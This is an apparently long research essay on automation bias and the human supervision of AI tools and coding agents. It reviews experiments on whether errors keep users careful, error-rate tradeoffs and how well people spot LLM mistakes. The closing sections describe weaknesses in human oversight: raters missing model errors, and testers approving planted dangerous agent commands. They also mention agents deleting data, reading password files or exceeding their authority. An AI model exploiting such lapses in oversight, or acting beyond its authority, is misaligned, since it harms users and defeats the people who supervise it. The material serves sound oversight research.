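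People can open the right readings and still miss what they show. Of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The simulation stopped as soon as they had decided, and when the researchers asked what they had seen, four of the five could not report it correctly. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 people who accepted a false diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A failure could therefore lead people to open more of the readings without making them more likely to find an error.

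*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that Manzey wrote with Parasuraman, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments seem to conflict with that conclusion unless "prevent" means "eliminate". Two students who had already seen a false diagnosis still accepted another, but far more did so in the groups without that experience. Practice with failures seems to reduce the bias, at least for the same kind of failure and for a short time, while warnings alone left many people susceptible to it.

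### Supervising a coding agent

An AutoCAMS operator who wants to check a diagnosis knows which readings to open, but someone checking a program an AI wrote first has to think of what might be wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". They then studied whether a visible failure helps people think of what might be wrong in the next task.

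Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed two rounds of three short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third. Participants could submit their work only after it passed a set of automatic tests, which they knew covered only basic functions. Code with a visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained the problem, but code with a silent defect did pass. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

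Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. When they missed one, they usually still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 (34 of the 43 cases). In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required tests, but often they only reran the example provided or asked the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35 tasks. In five of those they failed to recognise what it meant, much like the Berlin students.

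A visible failure made little difference overall. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before it in a round and 40% of those that came after. But the result seemed to depend on what happened between the visible failure and the later silent defect.

| When the silent defect came | Defects fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visible failure in that round | 14 of 36 | 39% |
| Immediately after it | 12 of 24 | 50% |
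| After it, with one correct task in between | 1 of 11 | 9% |

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success may be enough to undo this. The difference between 50% and 9% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The 11 tasks in the last row came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

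The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The last two rows add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, but the reported 40% would be 14 of 35. If the missing success belongs in the last row, that row becomes 2 of 11, and the evidence for a rapid loss of attention is even weaker.

Fading attention does not explain the pattern well. If the effect of a visible failure had worn off, participants should have gone back to fixing about 39% of the defects, or roughly four of the 11, but they fixed one. Something else probably lowered the figure, unless the result was due to chance or a success left people less careful than they had been before any failure.

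These six participants may have had harder tasks, because different tasks appeared at different points in the sequence. The share of people who fixed a silent defect ranged from 75% for the billing task to 8% for a task about overlapping class times, in which the agent's code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average result (p = 0.020). But only two of the six tasks appeared both immediately after a failure and after a gap, so there is little basis for separating the effect of the gap from the effect of the task.

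Position in the round is another possible cause. With three tasks in a round, a defect that followed a visible failure and then a correct task always came last, when people may have been tired or in a hurry. Defects that came immediately after a failure were sometimes second and sometimes last. Comparing only the defects that came last would remove this difference in position but leave even fewer people.

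The 39% in the first row is also an imperfect baseline, because half of the 36 "before" tasks were in the second round, when every participant had already seen a visible failure. Each participant had the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds. If the orders were evenly balanced across participants, 12 of these 18 second-round tasks came after a visible failure and then exactly one correct task, like those in the last row. Reporting these 12 separately would roughly double the evidence on whether one success undoes the effect, although participants had also seen their first-round results by then.

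### Learning from the results

After the first round, participants learned how their three solutions had performed, which may have helped them more than the visible failures did. They had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in that round, and they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the next, a statistically significant improvement after adjusting for the task. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, failed one, and concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

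Participants' checks on the silent-defect tasks improved from the first round to the second, although they did extra checking about as often (in about 92% of tasks, then 91%). The share of checks that produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which participants recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Their average confidence barely changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Like the students who regained their trust in AFIRA, they had no lasting loss of confidence.

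This could fit the Berlin finding that people learn about the kind of failure they experience. Programmers who see a test fail learn to read the test results, which don't help with a defect that passes the tests. They learn about silent defects when they find out that a solution was wrong even though it had passed.

Practice could also explain the improvement. By the second round, participants had completed three tasks with the agent, become familiar with the tests and learned what kinds of requirement to look for. Everyone saw their results between the rounds, so no group had the same practice without seeing results. Some participants may also have guessed that the study was about hidden defects, which would have made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

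Skill probably limits how much people can learn from any failure. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. A beginner who becomes suspicious of an agent's code may still be unable to find what is wrong with it.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would separate the factors that these studies mixed together. It would randomly assign people to see only correct work, read a general warning, see a visible failure, or accept a silent defect and learn about it afterwards. They would then complete 0, 1, 5 or 20 tasks on which the AI was correct, followed by one on which it made an error. This error would be of a kind they had already seen for some people and of a different kind for others. Researchers could then measure how long the effect of the earlier experience lasts and how far it transfers to other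 kinds of error.

To rule out practice as an explanation, everyone would do the same total number of tasks, with any extra ones before the initial experience. Each task would appear equally often in every position and every group. Each participant would face only one final error, because finding or missing it could change how they treated the next. The researchers would also have to record how often people rejected or needlessly reworked correct output, because people might catch the final error only because the earlier failure had made them suspicious of everything.

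Such a study would need many more people than the existing ones. If a visible failure raises the share of silent defects that people fix from 39% to 50%, an experiment would need about 320 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect as large as the improvement between the two rounds, from 28% to 51%, would require about 70 people per group.

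Laboratory sessions could cover 20 tasks, and participants could return after a week, as they did in Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell's study. To find out whether one failure still matters after months of good performance, researchers would have to follow people in their ordinary jobs. They would then have to wait for the AI to make a mistake they could identify with certainty, or plant one.

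## Whether some error rate avoids both overreliance and disuse

If a failure makes people more careful for a while, some error rate might keep them careful without driving them away. Economic theory gives this idea some support. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Guan and colleagues showing that the most accurate machine may not give the best joint result, because people respond to its accuracy. But there may be no rate at which errors are both common enough to keep people checking and rare enough that the machine is worth using and people keep using it.

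### How unreliable an aid can be and still help

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with and without an imperfect diagnostic aid. The users could see all the raw information behind the aid's judgements, and they knew from training or instructions that it could be wrong. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, a comparison usually scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 otherwise. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to these scores, and it crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Below that reliability, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

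Taken at face value, this puts an upper limit of about 30% on a useful error rate. The limit is less certain than it looks. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line was

effect of the aid = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

where the effect is the difference in performance with and without the aid, in standard deviations. It crosses zero at 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. One of the two was Dixon and colleagues' experiment with a joystick, a gauge and aids that were right 60% of the time.

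Aids with similar reliability had very different effects in different jobs, as some of the results that Rein and colleagues collected show.

| Task | Aid's reliability | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a display, with nothing else to do | 67% | +2.9 and +3.2 |
| Air traffic control, by certified controllers | 67% | +0.1 |
| A secondary task while operating a simulated drone | 64% | −0.8 to −0.4 |
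| Watching a gauge while steering with a joystick | 60% | −2.4 to +0.4 |

An aid that is wrong one time in three can greatly help someone with a single task but burden someone who is already busy. The studies also differed in other ways, so workload may not fully explain the difference, but a designer can't assume that 70% reliability is the limit for every job.

### Both failures at the same rate

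People often depend on an aid even when it makes them perform worse. Wickens and Colcombe report that people depend on an aid less as it becomes less reliable, but that below about 75% reliability they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it.

Effort is one possible reason. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts an AI's answer when

AI's chance of being right > person's chance of being right − (cost of effort / value of a right answer)

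Suppose someone working alone would be right 80% of the time, and the effort of working out an answer offsets 15% of the value of a right one. They will accept advice from any AI that is right more than 65% of the time, even if they know it is less accurate than they are, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

Victor Riley's experiments in the 1990s found both low use of automation and continued use of the same kind of automation while it was failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes how students classified characters as letters or numbers while keeping a marker on target. They could hand the classification to automation that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high, and this share did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the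 whole time it was failing. Some of the low use was sensible, since automation that is right half the time is no better than guessing between letters and numbers.

Disuse also persists when an aid is very good. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid with a *d′* of 3, which would make it right about 93% of the time if half the trials contained a signal and it favoured neither answer. People using it performed nearly as badly as the least efficient strategies the researchers modelled, and they combined their judgement with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs.

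Complacency persists even when automation is poor. In May, Molloy and Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, even people with the least reliable automation caught fewer failures than people who monitored entirely by hand, so by that standard even the lowest reliability did not end complacency. The standard is strict, because someone whose automation handles half the malfunctions has good reason to look at the gauges less often than someone who has to handle them all. The result shows that making automation worse did not restore the attention that people pay when they have no automation, but it doesn't prove that the people with automation monitored badly.

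There is therefore no safe middle range of error rates between overreliance and disuse. Wickens plots trust against reliability, and his chart shows that people can trust a machine too much or too little at almost any level of reliability. Two colleagues using the same machine can make opposite mistakes. If one accepts everything and the other rejects half of what is correct, extra errors may make the first more careful, but they are also likely to make the second trust the machine even less.

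### What people will pay for an unreliable tool

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much use falls as errors become more common. Its 577 American participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from prompts supposedly written by someone else. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, depending on the group. To keep participants engaged, the researchers paid them 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed.

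Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one, with a reward of 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much used the tool and paid that price rather than their bid. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance would be worth 50 cents times the tool's success rate.

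| Errors in the ten demonstrations | Average bid | Value at the same success rate | Bid as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents | 60% |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents | 69% |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents | 84% |

Each increase in errors lowered the bids by a small but statistically significant amount, so there was no range in which people ignored the added errors. But the bids fell by only 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20 cents, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's broad sense. On average, people undervalued the tool at all three error rates, most of all when it made the fewest errors, and the gap narrowed with more errors only because the tool became worth less.

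The comparison between bids and values is rough because participants wrote their own prompts in the second part. Someone who expected to write worse prompts than those in the demonstration had reason to bid less than 45 cents after seeing one error. People may also have bid less because they disliked gambling or didn't want to write a prompt. The fall in bids as errors increased is stronger evidence than the gap between bids and value, because the errors each person saw were chosen at random.

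The same errors also affected people differently. Among participants who saw five errors on easy diagrams, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid about 9 cents less than those who did so often. This finding by Anthis and colleagues is exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that an error rate one group tolerates could put another off. The experiment also didn't test how errors affect attention, because participants had no output to check before they were paid.

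### Counting the errors that get through

Anyone who wants errors to keep users attentive has to show that the extra attention outweighs the extra errors. The sum is short:

errors that get through = error rate × share of errors that users miss

If a machine is wrong 2% of the time and its users catch 30% of the errors, uncaught errors make up 1.4% of its output. If the machine is wrong 4% of the time, users must catch 65% of the errors to keep that figure at 1.4%. Whenever the error rate doubles, the share of errors that users miss has to halve to keep uncaught errors from increasing.

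The starting point of 30% is only an illustration. In a test of three AI agents that rate teaching videos, experts who reviewed the ratings caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted (*EduPanel*, 2026). The table shows how much detection would have to rise from each starting point.

| Error rate | Detection needed, starting from 30% | Detection needed, starting from 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 44% |
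| 3% | 53% | 63% |
| 4% | 65% | 72% |
| 10% | 86% | 89% |

The experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Even the rate for the largest errors was well below the 72% needed if the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%. The experts might have been more alert if errors had been more frequent, but they would have had to become better at spotting errors of every size than they were at spotting the largest.

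Detection also gets harder to raise as it improves. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a common formula for this, in which *s* is the effort a person puts into checking and *α* is how good they are at it:

share of errors detected = 1 − e^(−*αs*)

By this formula, going from 30% to 65% takes nearly three times the effort, and the person has to make that effort on every output, right or wrong. A less skilled checker, with a smaller *α*, must add more effort to offset the same rise in errors.

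Experiments that changed only the error rate show little sign of such large gains. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, participants detected about the same share of errors whether a display was wrong 5% or 30% of the time, so they missed roughly six times as many errors at the higher rate. The participants with variable reliability in the 1993 complacency experiment did pass the test, but because the reliability varied, not because of the number of errors.

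An error counts as caught only if someone corrects it. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with the AI's wrong ratings but rarely changed their own. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct ratings. If the AI made 20 errors in 1,000 ratings, experts like these would disagree with about 9 of the errors and 98 of the correct ratings.

A full account must therefore include the correct outputs that users reject. Suppose that raising the error rate from 2% to 4% lifts detection from 30% to 80%, above the 65% needed to reduce the number of accepted errors, but also raises the share of correct outputs that users reject from 1% to 5%. Out of 1,000 outputs, users then accept 8 errors instead of 14 and reject 48 correct outputs instead of about 10. The change prevents 6 accepted errors but adds 38 rejected correct outputs. Before counting the time spent on checking, it is worthwhile only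 if accepting an error does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a correct output.

### Stakes, the cost of checking and workload

The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile depends on the stakes. Under the rule given earlier, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above *c* / (*d* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of the check, *d* the chance that it finds an error and *L* the loss if the error gets through. If *d* is 80%, the thresholds are as follows.

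| | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Check costs 2 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Check costs 10 | 12.5% | 1.25% |

High stakes lower the threshold, so people with a lot to lose should keep checking even a very good machine. A heavy workload raises it, because checking takes time from other tasks. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught nearly all the failures when they had no other tasks. Giving them a worse machine would only have added errors, whereas reducing busy people's workload might improve their monitoring without adding any.

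A threshold like this is also the best theoretical argument that some error rate can be useful. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people make a full effort while the AI's reliability is below a threshold and abruptly cut back above it, so a slightly more reliable AI can lower output. A designer might then get more output by keeping reliability just below the threshold.

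Figures from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a test in which an AI model reviewed drafts written by AI, show the downside of that. The researchers told the reviewer to count each lookup of a line in a company's accounts as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it beats no check when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. If a reviewer has only those two options, it should check nothing at an error rate of 4%, letting every error through at an average loss of 24 minutes per draft. At 5%, it should check everything, which takes 27 minutes per draft. The higher error rate therefore leads to final results with no errors, but the total loss of time is greater.

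Partial checks remove even that benefit. With a single lookup, the AI reviewer caught 32% of the errors. At error rates of both 4% and 5%, one lookup costs less overall than checking everything or nothing, so a reviewer minimizing costs would make one lookup at either rate. Raising the error rate from 4% to 5% would then increase the share of drafts with missed errors from 2.7% to 3.4%. These detection rates come from software rather than people, with 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, but many human checkers can also choose a quick look over a full inspection.

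The argument holds for any set of options. However much a person checks, a higher error rate never improves the overall result. So someone who bears all the consequences and always chooses the best amount of checking cannot gain from extra errors. Extra errors can help only when people check too little, either because they overestimate the machine or because someone else suffers most of the loss. The second reason may have applied to Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who earned at most a modest bonus for accuracy.

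An employer in that position could pay people to find errors instead of adding more. If a check costs the worker 2 and finds 80% of errors, the bonus for each error caught must be at least 25 when one output in ten is wrong, and 250 when one in a hundred is. The employer pays the larger bonus a tenth as often, so the average cost per output is the same, and a tenth as many errors get through. Real contracts are harder to write, and according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis by Bastani and Cachon found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

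*Flow-by-Flow* also points out that better AI can increase the number of cases. If AI triples the applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%. Reviewers would also have less time for each case, so they could catch fewer errors, which would make the increase larger. Such an agency would gain more from limiting the number of cases or hiring reviewers than from using a machine that made more errors.

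### Finding a useful rate, if there is one

None of these studies measured everything needed to tell whether some error rate avoids both overreliance and disuse. Wickens and Dixon's synthesis compared performance with and without an aid but did not look for the best error rate among useful aids. Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use a tool but not whether users checked its output, and the lowest error rate they tested was 10%, far higher than that of most equipment people learn to trust.

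A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to machines with different error rates, such as 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, but the same kinds of error. Researchers would record the share of errors that people corrected, the share of correct output they rejected, the time they spent checking, the quality of their other work and how many stopped using the machine. They could then add up the losses at each rate. A higher error rate would be useful if its total loss were lower than the loss at 0.5%. Repeating the experiment with higher stakes and heavier workloads would show whether the best rate changes as the thresholds imply. Some groups would also need a varying rate with the same average, to separate the effect of variation from that of frequency.

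Comparing even two of these rates would take a lot of data. Suppose that people caught 30% of errors when 2% of outputs were wrong, and 75% when 4% were wrong. The errors they missed would then fall from 1.4% of outputs to 1.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 12,000 outputs in each group, or 200 people checking 60 outputs each, and more if people differed much in skill. Each person in the 2% group would encounter only about one error, too few to learn the machine's error rate from experience. People would have to work with the machine for weeks before their behaviour reflected its error rate.

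## Whether users notice the errors of current AI systems

An error can correct a user's trust only if the user notices it. In the cockpit simulations, participants could usually see a malfunction that the automation had missed by checking the right gauge, so noticing it depended mainly on whether they looked. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer sees any error in it, but the error may look no different from the correct sentences around it.

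### Errors that look like correct work

Anyone who knows a gauge's normal range can spot a bad reading, but text has no such range. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. Citations, a clear structure and an assertive tone can also make a model's answer look like an expert's. These signs are somewhat informative in people, who often hesitate or stay vague when they don't know a subject, but a model can produce them whether it is right or wrong.

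Errors in finished work are hidden in a similar way, as when the coding agent's billing program passed its tests but ignored refunds. Many users know about this risk. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how often coding agents ask for input, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Their most common concern was subtle bugs that pass review, which 13 of them named.

Even when users notice an error, they may learn little from it about where the next one will be. A sensor that gives one false reading will probably give more until someone repairs it. But a language model does many different tasks, and failing at one may have little to do with failing at another. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can create an "illusion of universal competence", which hides a model's weaknesses in particular fields.

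A model's abilities can be uneven even within a narrow subject. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested three recent models on six questions about visual details in films. All three failed to name the vehicle one character drives but were often right about the other details. A user might have trusted the models too little after starting with the vehicle question, or too much after starting with the others.

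Bansal and colleagues' warning that updates can undo what users have learned applies here too. In *EduPanel*, AI agents that rate teaching videos overrated visual qualities by an average of 0.67 points on a five-point scale, but overrated qualities that depended mainly on the transcript by only 0.24. When the researchers replaced the Gemini model with a GPT model, the average bias on visual qualities almost disappeared. Experts who had learned to discount the visual scores would then have been correcting for a bias that was mostly gone.

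### Doubting, checking and deciding

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. A hallucination is plausible output that does not match the facts or sources it should reflect. The review distinguishes between doubting a hallucination, checking it against another source, and deciding whether to act on it. A user who checks can still miss the error.

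Suppose users doubt half of the wrong answers they receive, check 60% of those they doubt, and find the error in 70% of their checks. They would discover 21% of the errors. If they doubted every answer but checked and found errors at the same rates, they would still discover only 42%, and they would spend far more time checking correct answers. This may be one reason general warnings had weak and mixed effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

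Most research does not measure doubt, checking and reliance separately. All 18 studies listed in the review examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. As a result, when people follow a wrong answer, researchers often can't tell whether those people never doubted it, didn't bother to check it, or checked it and missed the error. One of the listed studies, by Liu and colleagues, recorded what 77 people did while using a model whose answers contained planted misinformation. Participants who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs, and they sometimes hesitated over misinformation but accepted it anyway.

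None of the studies compared how carefully people treat different kinds of content, such as an airline's refund rules and a general description of a city. It is therefore unclear whether users are more careful when errors are more likely or more harmful. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Like the Royal Majesty's officers, the customer had access to an accurate source but no obvious reason to consult it.

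Professionals miss such errors too. Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Courts have punished lawyers for filing documents that cite nonexistent cases. The lawyers could have caught these citations by looking them up, so they probably either didn't doubt them or didn't take the time to check.

### Contradictions and sources as clues

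Some wrong answers contain a visible sign of error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. They took inconsistencies, or statements that can't all be true, as a sign that an answer was unreliable. For example, an answer might say that Paris has hosted three Summer Olympics but list only two.

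Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation and with and without links to sources.

| What the answer included | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Higher | Higher |
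| Sources | Higher, though by less than with an explanation | Lower |
| An explanation with an inconsistency | n/a | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

An inconsistency in an answer can alert readers to an error they would otherwise miss, even if they know nothing about the subject. Sources help by making an answer easier to check. However, both sources and explanations made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which they might have needed to find an error.

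The evidence on inconsistencies is weaker than that on explanations and sources. Kim and colleagues used inconsistencies that arose naturally in models' responses, so the questions that produced them may have differed from the others in ways that also affected reliance. Inconsistencies also can't help users notice an error that fits with the rest of the answer. If models' consistency improves faster than their factual accuracy, a larger share of the remaining errors will lack this clue.

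### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Users who doubt an answer and can't check it can instead leave the question open. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked the six film questions and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time. The researchers had chosen the questions for this, so that sensible reliance on a good source couldn't explain heavy use of the AI.

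In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, incentive | With AI, incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | n/a | n/a |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | n/a | n/a |
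| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the incentive at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without incentives, people with the AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Since people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, it must have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own. In the second experiment, their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI.

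In the third experiment, incentives reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions and raised accuracy with the AI from 11% to 16%, so people could evidently be more careful when they had a reason to be. The researchers had expected the AI to weaken the effect of incentives on how often people declined to answer, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments.

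They were still not nearly careful enough to avoid losing money. In the third experiment, people with the AI and the incentive answered correctly 16% of the time and declined to answer 8% of the time, so they were wrong 76% of the time. At those rates, someone would lose about 36 cents over the six questions. By the same calculation, someone without the AI would lose about 3 cents, and someone who declined every question would lose nothing.

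The number of requests also suggests that people didn't notice the errors. Participants without incentives asked for advice on more than five of the six questions, although nearly all of it was wrong. Anyone who recognised the first few answers as false would probably have stopped asking. But the questions were deliberately obscure, and most people's experience with AI would not have prepared them for a model that was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when an AI is usually right and following it would often be reasonable.

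### Raters who see a model's suggestions

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied models that were right more than half the time. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items that resemble overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. At least three people rated each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer.

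Raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons but no confidence levels. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers, and raters edited these and answered the rest.

Overall accuracy changed little: it was 62.5% alone, 61.7% with the possible answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet had got wrong when tested separately, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini had got wrong. The table converts the published percentages into right answers per 1,000 items.

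| | Raters alone | Raters with help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| **All items, possible answers from Sonnet** | **625** | **617** |
| Gemini wrong (366 items) | 132 | 80 |
| Gemini right (634 items) | 493 | 565 |
| **All items, smaller questions from Gemini** | **625** | **645** |

With the help, people therefore gave more right answers where the model was right and fewer where it was wrong. These changes roughly cancelled out, so an organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would miss them. If it employed people mainly to catch the model's mistakes, they would catch about 40% fewer with the help. On unsafe detailed plans, for example, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the possible answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions.

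Shi and colleagues call these results "observational condition comparisons" and say the comparisons do not identify the causal effect of the help. The study also cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of help from the effects of the two models that supplied them. The advice people saw could differ from the model's answer in the separate test, especially on two sets of factual questions where the tested models could search the web and the advising models could not.

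Another result suggests that people found the wrong answers convincing. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test about lying models and 16% of the time on a test drawn from emotional conversations. Choosing at random from three answers would have found it about a third of the time. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Perhaps Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or perhaps people and models are prone to the same mistakes.

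### Experts who know that the AI can be wrong

The 12 experts in *EduPanel* detected 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores, despite having several advantages over these raters. They scored every video themselves before seeing the AI's scores, and the researchers told them to verify those scores rather than copy them. The researchers also kept only planted errors that someone could confirm from the video. The experts noticed undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

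These figures show that the experts could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent. If one takes a planted error and a correct score at random, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But this would not be enough for a user to learn how reliable a system is. If *e* is the true error rate, a user who catches errors and objects to correct outputs at the experts' rates will see

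apparent error rate = 0.44 × *e* + 0.10 × (1 − *e*)

| True error rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10.7% |
| 10% | 13.4% |
| 30% | 20.2% |

This user would underestimate the best system and overestimate the worst. A fifteenfold increase in errors would less than double the number the user thinks they have seen. Imperfect noticing could therefore cause poor resolution even in someone who learns perfectly from what they notice. It also weakens the case for adding errors, because the user would learn nothing from many of the extra ones. The calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same as errors become more common, but people who suspected that a system was bad might look harder for errors.

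People's knowledge limits which errors they can notice, however hard they look. The narrator of one biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct before seeing the AI's comments, which flagged the mistake. One expert wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation. If the AI had made the same mistake itself, these experts would probably have missed it too.

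### Approving and interrupting agents

Some of an AI agent's errors never appear in the work it hands over. A coding agent can delete data or read a password file while producing a good program. Many agents therefore ask permission before they run a command, so the user has to judge actions as well as results.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of the agent's actions without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions this way more often than others. This doesn't fit well with the idea that hearing about failures makes people careful. But heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so knowing about incidents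 may not have made anyone less careful.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. People understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as outputs, logs and changes to files, and were less sure about what they could not see. The paper also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

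Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most of the requests are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. Users may reject plans more often because they can compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas judging a command takes technical knowledge and has little benefit when nearly every command is harmless.

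To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because the article argues for replacing manual approval with the company's automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where approving a bad command would have had no consequences for them. And people who approve requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so the 5% rate may partly reflect which testers got that far.

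Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

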